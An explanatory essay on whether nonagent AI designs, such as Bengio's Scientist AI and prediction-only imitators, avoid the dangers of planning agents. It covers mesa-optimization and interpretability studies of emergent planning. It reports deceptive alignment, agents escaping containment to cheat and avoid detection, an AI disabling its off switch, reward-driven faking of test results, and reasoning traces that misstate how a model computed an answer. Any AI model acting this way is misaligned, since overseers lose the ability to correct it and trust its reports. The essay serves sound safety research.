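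*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with choosing the next thought. It adds an "Explainer", which proposes intermediate claims that might help with a question, such as the outline of a proof. The predictor then estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The system may also search databases or run code, but any learned part that selects these tools must be trained based on whether it improves the predictions. Any further agency comes from the scaffold, which is ordinary code that people can inspect.

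So they accept that something has to choose the next thought, but deny that it needs goals in the outside world. This replies directly to Yudkowsky's supposition, though only in theory. It explains how a predictor might manage its thinking, but not whether the predictor could keep up with agents that learn from the results of their actions.

The same paper also proves a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

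$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors that make equally large errors. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't give values for R or C. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and C to be small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects. Someone who doubts either expectation can accept the theorem without being reassured. The paper also doesn't cover deliberate misuse. It gives requirements for turning raw text into claims about who said what, but no finished method.

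*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI can't reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful AI. If the Scientist AI is equally powerful, people might as well use it instead of the untrusted AI. Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. They still want it to serve as a guardrail because companies may build agents regardless of the risks.

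Another problem is that some forecasts are self-fulfilling. If an AI announces that a bank is safe, depositors may stay calm, and if it announces that the bank will fail, they may cause a run. Either forecast could come true, so accuracy alone doesn't settle which to publish. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that Scientist AI's scaffold has to make this choice. Bengio and colleagues want the scaffold to follow written rules that people can audit. That still involves choosing between outcomes, but people do so openly when they write the rules.

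Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero needs to train and evaluate core components at scale. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reported in September that Canada and Germany would contribute up to 300 million dollars.

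### Is agency a natural unit?

Yudkowsky defends the focus on agents by saying that the loop of observing, modeling, predicting and acting "seems to carve a lot of important concepts at their joints", meaning that it separates them along natural boundaries. Proposals that divide the loop often strike him as forced and harder to describe. This is his judgment about which ideas fit together, and other researchers have divided them differently.

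Bengio and colleagues separate forecasting from choosing. A goal involves an arbitrary preference, since a chess program could prefer losing to winning, but the data and starting assumptions determine a single correct probability for any consistent question. An image classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no goal in their sense, but one trained to give cats twice as much weight as dogs does. If they are right, prediction is at least as simple to describe as agency.

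In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, described general AI as a collection of services instead of a single system. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can grow more capable without any single system pursuing a long-term goal. A service may still go through the whole loop within its task, so Drexler's model doesn't require a nonagent. Its safety comes from limited goals, as in a task-directed AGI.

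Gwern summarizes Drexler as predicting that narrow tools will win economically, but argues that agents will, because people would rather be driven than given good directions and because human approval takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in each stock trade, making the software infinitely fast would only double the speed. By about 2007, human mistakes were deciding more and more games in chess tournaments for teams of humans and programs. Gwern also argues that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should at least match the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Gwern allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow the shift to agents.

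AI products have mostly borne out Gwern's economic prediction. In 2023, commenters on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the boom in generative AI, and Gwern with foreseeing the rush to turn the new models into agents. That rush continued through 2025 and 2026. Someone had predicted that society would reject autonomous agents for lack of a credible way to make them safe, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that this has not happened. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

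These products show what companies chose to build, which is weak evidence about what a well-funded nonagent could do. But demand for agents would threaten even a successful nonagent. Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do, following its answer, and feeding back the results.

### What a workable proposal would need

Yudkowsky sets out four requirements for building a nonagent that is safer than an agent and can still do something pivotal. Its designers would have to know (a) how to divide agency into its natural parts, (b) which properties of advanced agents cause which safety problems, and how, and (c) which internal functions a particular pivotal task needs. Together, these should let them (d) see where they can separate the useful functions from the dangerous ones.

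He contrasts this with the common suggestion that AIs without emotions would have no drive to compete with people. That suggestion fails on (b), because the paperclip AI didn't need emotions to disable its off switch.

The Scientist AI proposal does better. Bengio and colleagues address (a) by distinguishing forecasting from choosing, and (b) by claiming that dangerous agency requires goals. The proposal is weakest on (c). They name several uses, including research into safe superintelligence, but they don't show that prediction, with people doing the rest, would be enough for any particular pivotal task. Yudkowsky asks how an AI that answers questions would prevent the harm from somebody else's agent. A Scientist AI guardrail could block that agent's actions only if the agent's owner installed it.

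## Can planning reappear in an AI that was not designed to plan?

An AI can end up planning even if its designers left planning out, because they don't directly write most of a trained program's behavior. They choose a measure of success, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program scores well. Yudkowsky bases his other two imagined failures on this difference between what people design and what training produces.

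In one case, somebody builds an imitator, trained only to match the human behavior in its data, and expects it to be free of the dangers of planning. But people make plans, so the imitator has to reproduce their planning to predict what they will do, and the dangers end up "pretty much the same". In the other case, somebody builds a reinforcement learner, a program whose training reinforces whatever behavior has led to rewards. Nothing in its design forecasts or compares outcomes. After a huge amount of training, though, the policies that received the most reward turn out to compute consequences internally. The AI is now planning outside the loop that its designers built and can easily inspect.

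Yudkowsky assumes the imitation case for the sake of argument, and says both would count as failures if they happened. The arguments for expecting them are in other Arbital entries.

### Natural selection as a precedent

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* suggests that planning may be a default result of optimizing anything hard enough. Natural selection has no foresight, but it selected for reproduction so strongly that it eventually produced humans, who can plan. The argument applies only if the search space is general enough to include designs that plan. If those designs are among the most effective, a strong enough search may find one.

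Arbital's *Optimization daemons* uses the word "daemon" for an optimizer that forms inside a system under heavy optimization, especially if the new optimizer is more powerful than the original process or has different goals. Humans are daemons of natural selection. At first their goals matched reproductive success fairly well, which is why selection favored their brains. Then they began to share ideas, their abilities grew quickly, and their goals no longer reliably led to more copies of their DNA.

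The entry lists four ways to avoid daemons:

- keep the optimization too weak to produce one
- search only among programs too simple to contain one
- build an AI that understands the problem well enough not to create separate reasoners
- make sure that any reasoner it creates shares its goals and safety limits

The first condition seemed to hold for every system that existed when Arbital published the list, though nobody could be sure. The entry suggests a three-layer neural network with no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons as an example of the second.

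Evolution shows that selection can produce planners, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens. Of millions of species, only humans plan across such a wide range of subjects. But learned habits fail when conditions change, as the Pong player's did when its controls were reversed. Training on many changing tasks should therefore favor planning more than training on a single fixed task.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) introduced the usual formal terms for this idea. The training process is the "base optimizer", because it searches for numbers that make the program score well. If the resulting program runs its own search, it is a "mesa-optimizer". A program that labels photographs normally isn't one, even though training optimized it. Hubinger and colleagues ask when training will produce a mesa-optimizer and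 what objective it will have. The mesa-optimizer may not share the base optimizer's safety properties.

### Does copying a planner copy the danger?

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), Krueger argues that an imitator will probably learn an approximation of human planning. For example, an office worker might plan only as far as Friday and stop when the work is good enough. An imitator could learn to plan in a similar way but without the time limit, which could give it reasons the worker never had for gaining power. Krueger was unsure how much this mattered, and suggested that such errors might be harmless or designers might be able to exclude planners from the programs that training can find.

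Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that no human has ever taken total control of humanity. An AI that did so would be a terrible imitation, and training pushes against that. They also distinguish simulating a plan from carrying it out. Suppose part of an imitator works out which keystrokes would send emails and use a bank account to get computers manufactured, only to predict what a person would type. No computers will be made unless something sends those emails.

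If someone connects the imitator to an email account, it will send real messages, but a good imitator will send the ones a person would have sent. The danger therefore depends on whether the imitator plans differently from a person in a way that training didn't correct. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely, because the imitator would need a complicated theory in which people plan like humans in most situations and like perfect optimizers in a few. Their argument is convincing for situations that resemble the training data, but less so for rare opportunities, because planning only until Friday and planning without limit lead to the same choices on most ordinary days.

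Hubinger and colleagues also raised the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a learned planner behaves well during training so that training doesn't change its goals, then pursues those goals once people start using it. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons why an imitator wouldn't do this. A planner inside it wouldn't need to model a world that lasts beyond the next training adjustment. Training would also gradually remove any part that only approved an imitation computed elsewhere in the network. They limit this reply to imitation and note that the 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning.

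### Would mistakes about people be harmless?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about an imitator's errors in the discussion under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* before *Advanced nonagent* reached its final form. One of Yudkowsky's comments there is dated 31 December 2015.

Christiano starts with a genie that is safe as long as people instruct it, and turns it into a "pseudo-genie" that consults them only occasionally and otherwise acts on predictions of what they would say. He claims that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed too. He also claims, more strongly, that if people behave sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong. The catastrophe he worries about is an AI that intelligently pursues alien goals. An AI that misjudges what its user wants will do the wrong task,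 but that mistake doesn't give it a goal of its own. An AI also doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that its user won't give instructions that lead to the user's death.

Christiano sets aside one exception. The AI might make absurd predictions because it suspects that it is in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence is about to replace the human.

Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepts the weaker claim, but doubts that the AIs people ought to build could predict reliably at the most critical moments. A prediction can be reasonable given the evidence and still be badly wrong. In his example, a person looks into nine barrels, sees red balls and says "red" each time. The AI, which can't see inside the barrels, predicts "red" for the tenth, but it contains white balls. This prediction looks like an obvious blunder to the person but not to a good statistician.

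Small errors could also add up. Suppose an overseer has a 1% chance of raising some vital objection in each round of instructions. The best single guess is always that the overseer won't raise it, so an AI that acts on its best guess never hears the objection. Over 100 independent rounds, a real overseer would raise it at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

An AI that drew its predictions at random, with the right probabilities, would avoid this particular error. It would still need the right probabilities.

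Yudkowsky's main answer is that nobody has yet presented a design in which "anything that kills you is a prediction error". Such a design would solve the whole problem in principle if it could also do something pivotal. He expects that an AI searching for proposals its user would approve could find a fatal one that the user would approve by mistake. The user would then die even though the AI had predicted the approval correctly.

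Christiano replies that he is defending only one step of a longer program, the claim that most of the human involvement can be removed if someone can build a safe genie. He agrees that something may go wrong if an AI optimizes its plans to get past a predictor of human objections, and says this should never happen. They therefore agree that this kind of optimization is dangerous, but disagree about whether a complete design could avoid it.

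### What would count as planning?

Experiments can test part of this, but four findings are easy to confuse. An AI might represent a planner, as an imitator does if it models how the man with the bicycle weighs rain against lateness. It might plan within a task, as a chess program does. It might plan across domains, like the chess player who wants prize money to rent a car. Or it might have goals of its own that it would still pursue after the task ended.

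None of these findings implies the next. A novelist can work out a murderer's plan without wanting anyone dead, and a chess program has no aims once the game is over. The paperclip AI had a reason to disable its off switch only because it planned across domains and had a goal that a shutdown would prevent it from achieving.

### A puzzle player that learned to search

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no component for predicting what its moves would do. It learned from rewards over 250 million moves.

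The researchers looked for a plan with linear probes, simple formulas that try to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step there again and from which direction, and another predicted whether the player would push a box off the square and which way. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had computed much of the answer itself. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that wouldn't work.

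Bush and colleagues tried to change the plan, because being able to read it doesn't show that the network uses it. They made puzzles with a short route and a long route, and altered the network's internal activity to mark the short one as "never" and point toward the long one. An attempt counted as a success if the player solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also altered the activity by similar amounts in random directions.

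| Layer changed | Player walks the long way | Random change | Player pushes the box the long way | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The internal plan therefore helps to control what the player does. The researchers repeated the "never" signal at every step, so the result doesn't show that giving it once would be enough. Other evidence suggests that the player is searching. Its plans improved when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before moving, and it began to benefit from extra time at the same point in training as the plans appeared.

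This is a small-scale example of the first half of Yudkowsky's reinforcement case. Rewards alone produced a system that works out consequences, without the enormous optimization he imagined. The result gives less support to the second half, since probes with only 160 adjustable numbers each could find the hidden plan. But the researchers knew what to look for, and the network's layout matches the board square by square, whereas a plan to deceive an operator would have no such correspondence to guide them.

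The player plans within a task. Its world contains no off switch, and the experiment provides no evidence that it has a goal that continues after the puzzle ends. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Choosing the rhyme first

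A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways the model could write a rhyming line. It could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could choose the last word in advance and write toward it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, to improvise when writing poetry. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and it answered with a line ending in "rabbit". Patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" had already appeared at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the earlier words to lead up to "habit". They then inserted "rabbit" or "green"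 at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published are successes. The results therefore show that planning happens, but not how common it is.

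Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter test for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. An internal representation must both cause a later word and shape the words before it. They asked Qwen-3 models to complete a sentence about someone who handles financial records. A model has to settle on "accountant" before it can correctly write "an" instead of "a". The largest model they tested in detail, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the representation of "accountant" made the successful models worse, and strengthening it helped the models that had failed.

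Rhymes gave weaker results. The researchers could often push the larger models toward a new rhyme, but the words leading up to it didn't make that rhyme any easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time and have no general planning mechanism.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a researcher could easily mistake a representation for a plan. They tested 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could read information about the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity there with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, but the other models hardly ever did. They kept using the word they had to rhyme with, and made little or no use of the information at the line break. The main test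 used only five pairs of poems.

*What's the plan?* (Maar and colleagues, 2026) reports more widespread evidence of planning, in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It uses a two-part definition much like Hanna and Ameisen's. The disagreement may be partly due to differences in how the two studies altered the models' activity. All of these models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their limits don't reliably show what stronger models do.

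A model that plans a rhyme is planning within a task, toward a goal that lasts for one line. This finding supports part of Yudkowsky's imitation case, because models that learned largely by predicting text have picked up some of the foresight that writing requires. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished product with training beyond text prediction, and the Qwen-3 models were also trained to follow instructions, so these experiments don't show how much of the planning came from prediction alone.

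### Prediction followed by reinforcement

Today's leading language models combine Yudkowsky's two cases. Developers first train them to predict text, much of it by people who were planning something, and then reinforce whatever behavior succeeds at tasks. Prediction can teach a model to represent planning, and reinforcement can then reward it for using that representation. Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason the second stage might matter more. During prediction training, the model is always given the correct next word, even if it failed to prepare for it. A model that learns from its own attempts must continue from the words it has already written, so planning helps it more.

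This combination weakens Christiano's reassurance. Training an AI only to predict what a person would do discourages actions that no person would take, but reinforcement rewards those actions if they score highly. Reinforcement also searches for whatever the judge will approve, an arrangement that Christiano and Yudkowsky both considered dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's defense of imitators doesn't cover the reinforcement stage.

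Developers commonly try to keep some of the safety of imitation by penalizing a model for straying from its original predictions. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model would take an action with probability p, a new model that always takes it has a divergence of

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits. Suppose a programming assistant can fake a test result, and each bit costs it 0.01 points of reward. If the original model would have faked the result one time in a thousand, always faking it costs about 0.1 points. If it would have done so one time in a million, the cost is still only about 0.2. An assistant that gains half a point by cheating will cheat in either case.

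*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent when the original model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor can't be certain what that person would do, so it assigns some probability to actions the person would refuse. The systems of 2024 were too weak to fail in exactly this way, but the researchers trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the problem could matter in practice. They propose a stricter rule, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", under which doubt about whether the person would take an action counts against taking it.

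Planning is also less hidden than Yudkowsky pictured, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so people can read some of their plans. But the written reasoning may not match the model's actual computation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit along separate paths, then combined the results. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the one.
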